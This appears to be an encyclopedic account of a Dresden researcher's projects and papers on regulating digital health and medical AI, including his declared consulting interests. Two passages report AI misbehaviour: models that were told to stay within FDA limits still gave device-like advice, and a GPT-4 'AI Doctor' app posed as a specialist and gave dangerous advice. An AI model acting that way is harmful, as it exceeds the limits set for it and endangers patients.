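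ASSESS DHT covers the stage after CE marking, when a health system has to decide whether a product is worth using and paying for. European countries use different methods to decide this, so a company may have to make its case again in each one. The partners are writing a common manual for assessing digital health technologies, from telemedicine to AI that supports doctors' decisions. It will have separate routes for different types of product and guides on subjects such as cybersecurity. According to the EKFZ for Digital Health, the partners also plan a searchable library of evidence and a way to adopt products in phases.

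TU Dresden is one of 14 partners and does not lead the project. Mathias works on how digital products fit into existing regulatory and assessment systems. *Advancing the Assessment of Digital Health Technologies* reports that by 2026 the partners had moved on to validating the framework and that TU Dresden's diabetes department was taking part.

### PATH and the return to Ada

In the PATH project, Gilbert worked with his former employer again. The project originally focused on the data that people collect with watches, sensors and apps, which doctors and researchers rarely see. The partners set out to build a platform that would link these data with medical records and let patients control who uses them, according to TU Dresden's *Linking and sharing health data anonymously, securely and transparently* (2023). They chose diabetes and psychiatry as test cases.

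The main product is the Standard Health Consent. Each health app asks for consent in its own way, often in confusing terms. With the new system, users state once which data they are willing to share and for what purposes. The next app that supports the system can import those choices, and users can review or withdraw them on a single screen. The partners published the software as open source. They also tried the platform in psychiatric and diabetes care, but Ada Health's final report to the ministry, the *Sachbericht zum Verwendungsnachweis*, includes no results from either trial.

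The report gives much more detail on work outside the original plan. ChatGPT had come out two weeks before the project began, and at a meeting in May 2023 the partners agreed with the ministry's representative to add large language models. Ada then built a system that uses these models to monitor the accuracy of diagnostic software after launch, which is close to the automated testing Gilbert had described in his interview. They tested the system on Ada's own product, in use at CUF, Portugal's largest private health network.

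Doctors normally monitor such software by going through patient records and comparing the final diagnosis with the software's suggestions, which is expensive to keep up. Ada's system uses a language model that first decides whether a visit is suitable for the comparison, then translates the diagnosis in the notes into a condition that can be matched with the software's suggestions. The team tested the system on anonymised notes from 498 visits, using doctors' review of the same visits as the standard.

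The doctors considered 385 visits (77.3%) suitable. OpenAI's GPT-5 made the same decision as the doctors in 84.7% of cases, only modestly above the 77.3% that a program accepting every visit would have scored. It did far better at translating diagnoses. Among the visits that both it and the doctors considered suitable, it gave the doctors' exact answer in 93.6% and a plausible alternative in another 3.5%. The resulting estimates of how often the right diagnosis was Ada's first suggestion, or among its first three, did not differ significantly from those based on the doctors' review.

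The model can take over much of the routine matching, but someone still has to check which cases it leaves out. If it tended to leave out the difficult ones, the software would look more accurate than it is. Ada also acknowledges that the method needs testing in other settings. Gilbert co-authored the study, and the report lists most of its authors as Ada's contributors.

The ministry agreed to cover 70% of Ada's costs, up to about 639,000 euros, which was more than a quarter of its grant for the whole project. Ada spent less than planned and received about 506,000 euros.

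### Declared interests

Gilbert has financial ties to Ada as well as research ties. In the interest statements of his papers, he declares that he has or has had a consulting relationship with the company and holds share options in it. These options let him buy shares at a set price, so he stands to gain if Ada's value rises. He also lists Una Health, another PATH partner, as a consulting client.

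Gilbert's list of clients has grown. *Cybersecurity requirements for medical devices in the EU and US* (Mathias, Ostermann and colleagues, 2025) names seven: Ada, Una Health, Lindus Health, Flo, Thymia, the training company FORUM Institut and the investor High-Tech Gründerfonds. *Reforming medical device regulation in Europe* (Schönfelder, Melvin and colleagues, 2026) adds ICURA, Rock Health, Prova Health, Haleon, the European Commission's research directorate and Saudi Arabia's food and drug authority. The United Nations Development Programme paid for his work with the Saudi authority. ICURA, Rock Health and the research directorate had already appeared in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (2025), which came out several months before the cybersecurity paper.

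The journals print these statements at the end of the article, in different forms. The 2025 paper on policing the market separates financial interests from non-financial ones, such as Gilbert's seat on the advisory group of a study of device regulation that Ernst & Young coordinates for the European Commission. Schönfelder and colleagues list all interests in one paragraph, along with Gilbert's grants for PATH, CYMEDSEC and ASSESS DHT and his post as a News and Views Editor at *npj Digital Medicine*. He has held that post since 2024, according to TU Dresden's research portal, and his group also publishes in the journal.

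None of the three statements gives dates or amounts for the consulting work, and "has or has had" could refer to a current contract or one that ended years ago. Readers therefore learn that Gilbert has a stake in Ada, but not how large it is. This matters most where he argues for faster or more predictable approval, which would benefit companies like Ada. However, his clients include public authorities as well as companies.

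Schönfelder and colleagues argue for a central EU body for medical devices, citing a study in which companies complained in interviews of an "accountability vacuum". They attribute the study to the Commission's research directorate, so readers have to check the reference list to learn that Gilbert was its first author.

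## Publications and collaborators from Dresden, 2022 to 2026

Gilbert's main papers from Dresden are mostly policy arguments. He wrote them with his own group and with doctors, lawyers and a former regulator, Tom Melvin of Trinity College Dublin, who co-wrote several. Melvin had been a senior medical officer for devices at the Irish regulator and had co-chaired the European Commission's working group on clinical investigation and evaluation.

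### Better regulation

In *Learning From Experience and Finding the Right Balance* (2023), Gilbert, Anderson and colleagues set out the position behind much of the later work. The paper drew on two online workshops in 2022 about how Britain should regulate medical AI after Brexit. Besides Melvin, the co-authors were Stuart Anderson and Robin Williams from Edinburgh's social science school, Martin Daumer from the Technical University of Munich's computing school, and Phoebe Li from Sussex's law school.

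They argued that countries swing between too little regulation and too much. Lax oversight lets careless makers harm patients, and the resulting scandal leads to strict rules. If those rules keep useful products off the market, the shortage creates pressure to loosen them. The MDR was their main example. After scandals over implants, the EU demanded more evidence from makers, but it had too few notified bodies to check that evidence. Makers could therefore miss the requirements through no fault of their own. When the paper came out, the EU was about to give older devices more time to comply, which would help new ones only indirectly.

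They proposed treating a law much like a medical device. Legislators would define its purpose and assess its risks, an independent body would check it before approval, and someone would monitor how it worked in practice. A serious failure would lead to an investigation of the causes. For the MDR, this might have meant tracking how long manufacturers waited for a notified body and delaying some requirements when the queue grew. Gilbert and his co-authors acknowledged that the shortage would have been very hard to predict, because it depended on how many independent organisations chose to apply for the role, and that an oversight board would add another layer of bureaucracy.

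They favored flexible guidance under the MDR for medical AI in Europe rather than a new law, and suggested a panel of AI experts to advise on it. But the EU passed its AI Act the following year.

They thought the United States had managed digital health better. It has a single regulator, the FDA, which does its own research and works with four university centres. Since 2013 the FDA has also used *enforcement discretion*, under which it accepts that a low-risk product is a device but chooses not to apply the rules to it. They noted that the FDA had said little about how it would monitor these products. They also criticised a pilot scheme meant to fast-track trusted software makers, because its nine participants, including Apple, Samsung and Roche, were mostly large companies. The paper compares how the two systems work and has no figures on whether patients fare better under either.

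### Monitoring apps in use

A second paper from 2023, *Continuous Improvement of Digital Health Applications Linked to Real-World Performance Monitoring*, dealt with apps after their launch. Gilbert wrote it with Melvin, Cindy Welzel from the Dresden centre, Andreia Pimenta from Ada, and Ashley Stratton-Powell from the company RQM+. They extended the idea of agreeing changes in advance from software that learns to software that programmers edit by hand, because they saw no reason in principle why one kind of change should be safer than the other.

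Apps that change often need frequent checks, and they have the advantage of being able to question their users directly. Makers could also borrow the A/B test from web design, giving two versions to randomly chosen groups and comparing the results. The maker of an asthma diary might send half its users a reminder in the morning and half in the evening, then compare how many attacks each group records. Gilbert and his co-authors would allow such tests only for improvements that never expose users to unacceptable risk.

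Regulators accept surveys as evidence without defining them. In theory surveys are less demanding than clinical studies, but assessors often push makers to run them just as formally. The paper proposes quick surveys to pick up warning signs, followed by more careful studies to check them. It also recommends that respondents be representative of the app's users. This is difficult because users whom the app wrongly reassured may be in hospital or may have deleted it.

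In 2025 Mathias, Melvin, Gilbert and three others proposed making feedback tools compulsory in health apps and linking them to a national platform. EKFZ for Digital Health's *Digital Health Applications* (2025) compares the tools to app store ratings. A national platform would end makers' sole control of complaints, though it would still miss users who never respond.

### Whether chatbots need approval

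On 30 June 2023, TU Dresden announced a comment in *Nature Medicine* with a blunt title, "Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices". Gilbert wrote it with Melvin, the radiologist Hugh Harvey, the Dutch lawyer Erik Vollebregt, and Paul Wicks, whom he knew from his Ada years. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Software intended to help with diagnosis or treatment is a medical device in both the EU and the US, so a chatbot that offers such help needs approval. US law exempts some software that advises doctors, but only if it can explain its advice, which chatbots could not do.
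2. Approval requires tests, and a chatbot's range of possible answers is too wide to test. A conventional symptom assessment app chooses from a set list of conditions. A chatbot accepts any text and may answer the same question differently the next time.
3. Some of the answers are false. Gilbert said that chatbots often produce "highly convincing statements that are verifiably wrong", according to TU Dresden's *Dangerous chatbots* (2023). The underlying model has no built-in standard of medical truth to check them against.
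4. The maker of a medical device has to control its quality throughout development and use. The makers of general chatbots had not done this for medical advice.

The authors did not want to keep language models out of medicine. In a summary for DiMe's talk *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices* (2023), they advised developers to state a specific purpose, match their development work to the risk class, restrict what users can ask and what the model can answer, and manage quality throughout. For example, a hospital chatbot that only explained how to prepare for a colonoscopy could reject all other questions, so testers could work through most of what patients are likely to ask.

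Language models have improved greatly since 2023, which weakens the third step more than the others. A more accurate chatbot can still give an enormous range of answers, and its maker may still have no quality system for medical use. The advice to keep the purpose narrow has held up well. By 2025, regulators had shown they would approve generative AI applications with narrowly defined tasks, according to EKFZ for Digital Health's *Autonomous AI Agents in Healthcare*.

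The first step is the most open to dispute, because a general chatbot has no stated medical purpose. Four months earlier, Britain's device regulator, the MHRA, had written in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) that general-purpose models are unlikely to be devices if their developers make no medical claims for them. Models that developers adapt or promote for medical use probably are. An article in the National Law Review took a similar view of US law, arguing that there is no sign a company means to sell its chatbot as a source of medical advice unless it promotes it as one.

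The objection is strong as a reading of the law. The comment's title covers all chatbots, while its argument covers only those with a medical purpose. But a chatbot can function as a medical device even if its maker makes no medical claim. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) told two popular models to stay within the FDA's limits for software that is not a device. Both readily gave device-like advice in a range of scenarios. Instructing a model to stay within those limits is therefore a weak safeguard, although the result does not show what the makers intended.

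Gilbert's group later put more weight on what a chatbot does. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (2025), by Max Ostermann, Freyer, the psychiatrist Gerrik Verhees, Kather and Gilbert, argues that language models that act like therapists should count as medical devices. Some of these chatbots pose as licensed clinicians, according to Healthcare in Europe's *AI chatbots for mental health*. Judging products by their function would answer the objection, but it would also cover many products whose makers never mention medicine, and regulators would have to decide when sympathetic conversation becomes therapy. Gilbert and Verhees wrote a companion piece on AI characters with the legal scholar Mindy Nunez Duffourc. EKFZ for Digital Health's *Virtual companions, real responsibility* lists both papers.

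### Enforcing the existing rules

By 2024 Gilbert was working regularly with Jakob Kather, an oncologist and Professor of Clinical Artificial Intelligence at the same Dresden centre. In a commentary on cancer care, they wrote that policymakers could respond to AI models that can do many medical tasks by overhauling the rules, blocking the models, or forcing them into narrow uses, according to Bionity's *Cancer treatment*.

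They then wrote a longer review in *The Lancet Digital Health* with Freyer and Isabella Wiest, a researcher at a medical department in Mannheim. *A future role for health applications of large language models* (Freyer, Wiest and colleagues, 2024) called for new rules suited to language models and for regulators to enforce the existing ones in the meantime. Some apps that gave the public specific advice on diagnosis or treatment were on sale without the approval they needed. The review warned that regulators might be afraid to act in a market dominated by large technology companies. If they failed to act, harm to patients would eventually force them to, and the backlash could damage useful products too.

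Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert followed this up in January 2025 with *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*. The paper examines the example of Health Tracker: BP Monitor, an Android app from a Hong Kong company with an estimated five million or more downloads. The app recorded blood pressure and offered an "AI Doctor" that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Users could choose among cartoon specialists, such as a cardiologist, and paid for each question with credits, as in a game.

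Two reviewers held three invented conversations with the app, and two physicians assessed its answers:

- A user had chest pain that got worse on the stairs. The app mentioned a possible heart problem but advised an appointment with a cardiologist, when the user needed immediate care.
- Another had chest pain and shortness of breath after a long flight, which can mean a blood clot in the lungs. The app suggested jet lag and recommended rest, fluids and light exercise.
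- A third had the gene linked to a sister's fatal cancer and was "not sure I can go on". The app discussed genetic testing and missed the possible risk of suicide.

Three conversations are enough to show that the app could give dangerous advice while posing as a specialist, but too few to show how often it fails. Its claims made it a medical device. The authors also listed 16 health applications of language models from a search in November 2024, none of them approved as a device in the EU or US. Not all would need approval, since some only help with paperwork. The authors found no evidence that authorities in either place had acted against unapproved products of this kind.

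### Looser pathways for AI agents

Six months later, the group turned to AI agents. An agent in a cancer clinic might read a patient's file, send the scans to an image analysis program, look up the guidelines, draft a treatment plan and write the notes. A language model decides which tool to use next, how to handle errors and when the job is finished. Device law already fits poorly with products that change after launch, and it is also written for products with a narrow task and human supervision. Even if every tool in the clinic were approved, those approvals would not cover the language model's decisions.

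Freyer, Jayabalan and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming regulatory barriers to the implementation of AI agents in healthcare*, set out changes over three periods:

| Period | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Short term | Extend enforcement discretion to more products, or create a category outside device law for some systems with a medical purpose |
| Medium term | Offer voluntary alternative pathways, in which regulators rely less on a single check before launch and more on data from use |
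| Long term | Qualify agents somewhat like doctors, with more autonomy as they demonstrate safe and effective work |

They considered the medium-term options the most realistic. Regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test products under a regulator's supervision, take too much of the regulator's time to work on a large scale. The long-term idea marks a change of tone, because in January Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert had called a similar proposal by other researchers "highly speculative".

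The short-term proposals seem to conflict with the group's call for enforcement, since enforcement discretion means choosing not to enforce. *Policing the Boundary* had already proposed what its authors call a middle ground, in which regulators remove clearly unsafe products now and also create workable routes for responsible makers. They think the two depend on each other, because authorities are unlikely to act against bad products without public and political confidence in the rules.

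This is a convincing defence of the voluntary pathways. A maker would get to market faster in return for closer monitoring, and regulators could move its product back to the normal route for misconduct. Enforcement discretion is harder to defend for agents. *Policing the Boundary* recommends it only for products with little or no risk, and an agent that manages a patient's treatment would rarely be one. The threat of returning to the normal route also depends on regulators spotting misconduct and acting on it, and the group itself complained that they had not been doing so. When the comment came out, Gilbert did tell TU Dresden that regulators had to start preparing immediately, both to protect patients and to give makers clear requirements.

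### Living labs

Developers also need somewhere to test a new product before it goes on sale. In May 2025, Gilbert, Mathias, Schönfelder and four others published *A roadmap for safe, regulation-compliant Living Labs* in *Science Advances*. A living lab is a test setting close to everyday care, where patients and staff try out a product and give the developers feedback. The co-authors included the neurologist Tjalf Ziemssen, whose centre at Dresden's university hospital runs a living lab for multiple sclerosis. Members of the university's ethics committee also took part, according to EKFZ for Digital Health's *Living Labs in Medicine*.

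In a conventional clinical study, researchers may have to seek permission again before making a significant change to the product. Under the roadmap, they would agree on a range of changes in advance, much as in an algorithm change protocol. For example, the plan for testing an app that measures how people with multiple sclerosis walk might let the team change the wording and the exercise schedule, but not add advice on medication. If patients found the instructions confusing, the team could rewrite them the same week and record the new version.

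Oversight would become stricter as the product matured. Early concepts could have flexible, low-risk studies, while a nearly finished device would need the controls and records that support an application for approval. Patients could decide which data the lab collects and when, which is especially important with sensors they may not notice. In *Bridging Innovation and Regulation*, Gilbert said that living labs are not inherently riskier than other clinical research and that the same legal and ethical safeguards apply. Because a single hospital sees a limited range of patients, he suggested linking several labs, and said that the EU would have to invest in them.

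Gilbert also led work on AI that hospitals develop for their own use. He and Anke Diehl of University Hospital Essen produced guidance for these hospitals. EKFZ for Digital Health describes the guidance in *The EURAID Framework*.

### Two American events in January 2026

On 6 January 2026, the FDA loosened its guidance on software that helps health professionals make decisions. Some of this software was already exempt from device law, provided the professional could check the reasons for its advice. Under the previous guidance, software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options did not qualify. The FDA said it would not enforce device requirements on such software if only one recommendation was clinically appropriate and the product met the other conditions.

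This is enforcement discretion again, though for a much narrower group of products than AI agents. In a 2023 interview with ICU Management & Practice, Gilbert had praised the basic American approach, saying that it had "the balance approximately right". His conditions were that the software must show doctors the evidence for its advice without encouraging them to stop thinking, and that the FDA must enforce the line between devices and other software. The new guidance still requires that doctors be able to check the advice, but it lets more products through without review, which makes enforcing that line more important.

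The exemption does not apply to software that advises patients, so it did not settle the status of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI announced the next day. Users can connect their medical records and fitness apps to it and ask about their health. OpenAI says it is not for diagnosis, but an article from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center argues that such a statement is not enough to avoid regulation, and that the FDA leaves health chatbots unregulated.

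The objection to the 2023 comment is weaker for this version than for ordinary ChatGPT because OpenAI designed it for health questions, which brings it closer to the models that the MHRA considered likely to be devices. Given its stated purpose, whether it is a device is still arguable. The FDA's inaction fits the 2024 warning about regulators who are afraid of large companies, but a regulator could also fail to act because it simply accepted OpenAI's description. OpenAI initially left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, so the launch did not immediately test European law.

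### The call for European research centres

Later in 2026, Gilbert returned to a theme of his first governance paper, the lack of organised research behind European device law. In a comment in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, with Schönfelder as lead author, he and his colleagues called for European Centres of Excellence in Regulatory Science and Innovation. The other authors included the ophthalmologist Alastair Denniston, the computational medicine researcher Alejandro Frangi, the medical software specialist Christian Johner and the legal scholar Timo Minssen.

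Responsibility for devices in Europe is split among the Commission, national authorities, notified bodies and several expert groups, and nobody is in charge of overall strategy. Research on new testing methods is similarly scattered and often depends on short-term projects. The proposed centres would be university-led and would bring researchers together with regulators and companies. The US has had such centres for more than a decade, and Britain has recently set up its own. (Denniston and Frangi each lead a British one, and Gilbert's group would be an obvious candidate for a European one, so several of the authors have a professional interest in the idea.)

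The comment also calls regulating a product for a single intended purpose increasingly outdated, according to EKFZ for Digital Health. In 2023, Gilbert and his co-authors had told chatbot developers to choose a specific purpose. That is still sound advice for getting a product approved under current law, but it does not help with an agent that is valuable because it can do many things.

The proposed centres would advise regulators but could not replace them, make binding decisions or change that law. The authors acknowledge that this would leave some of the system's structural problems unsolved. They also warn that without clearly defined links to EU institutions, the centres could produce good research that never reaches official guidance.
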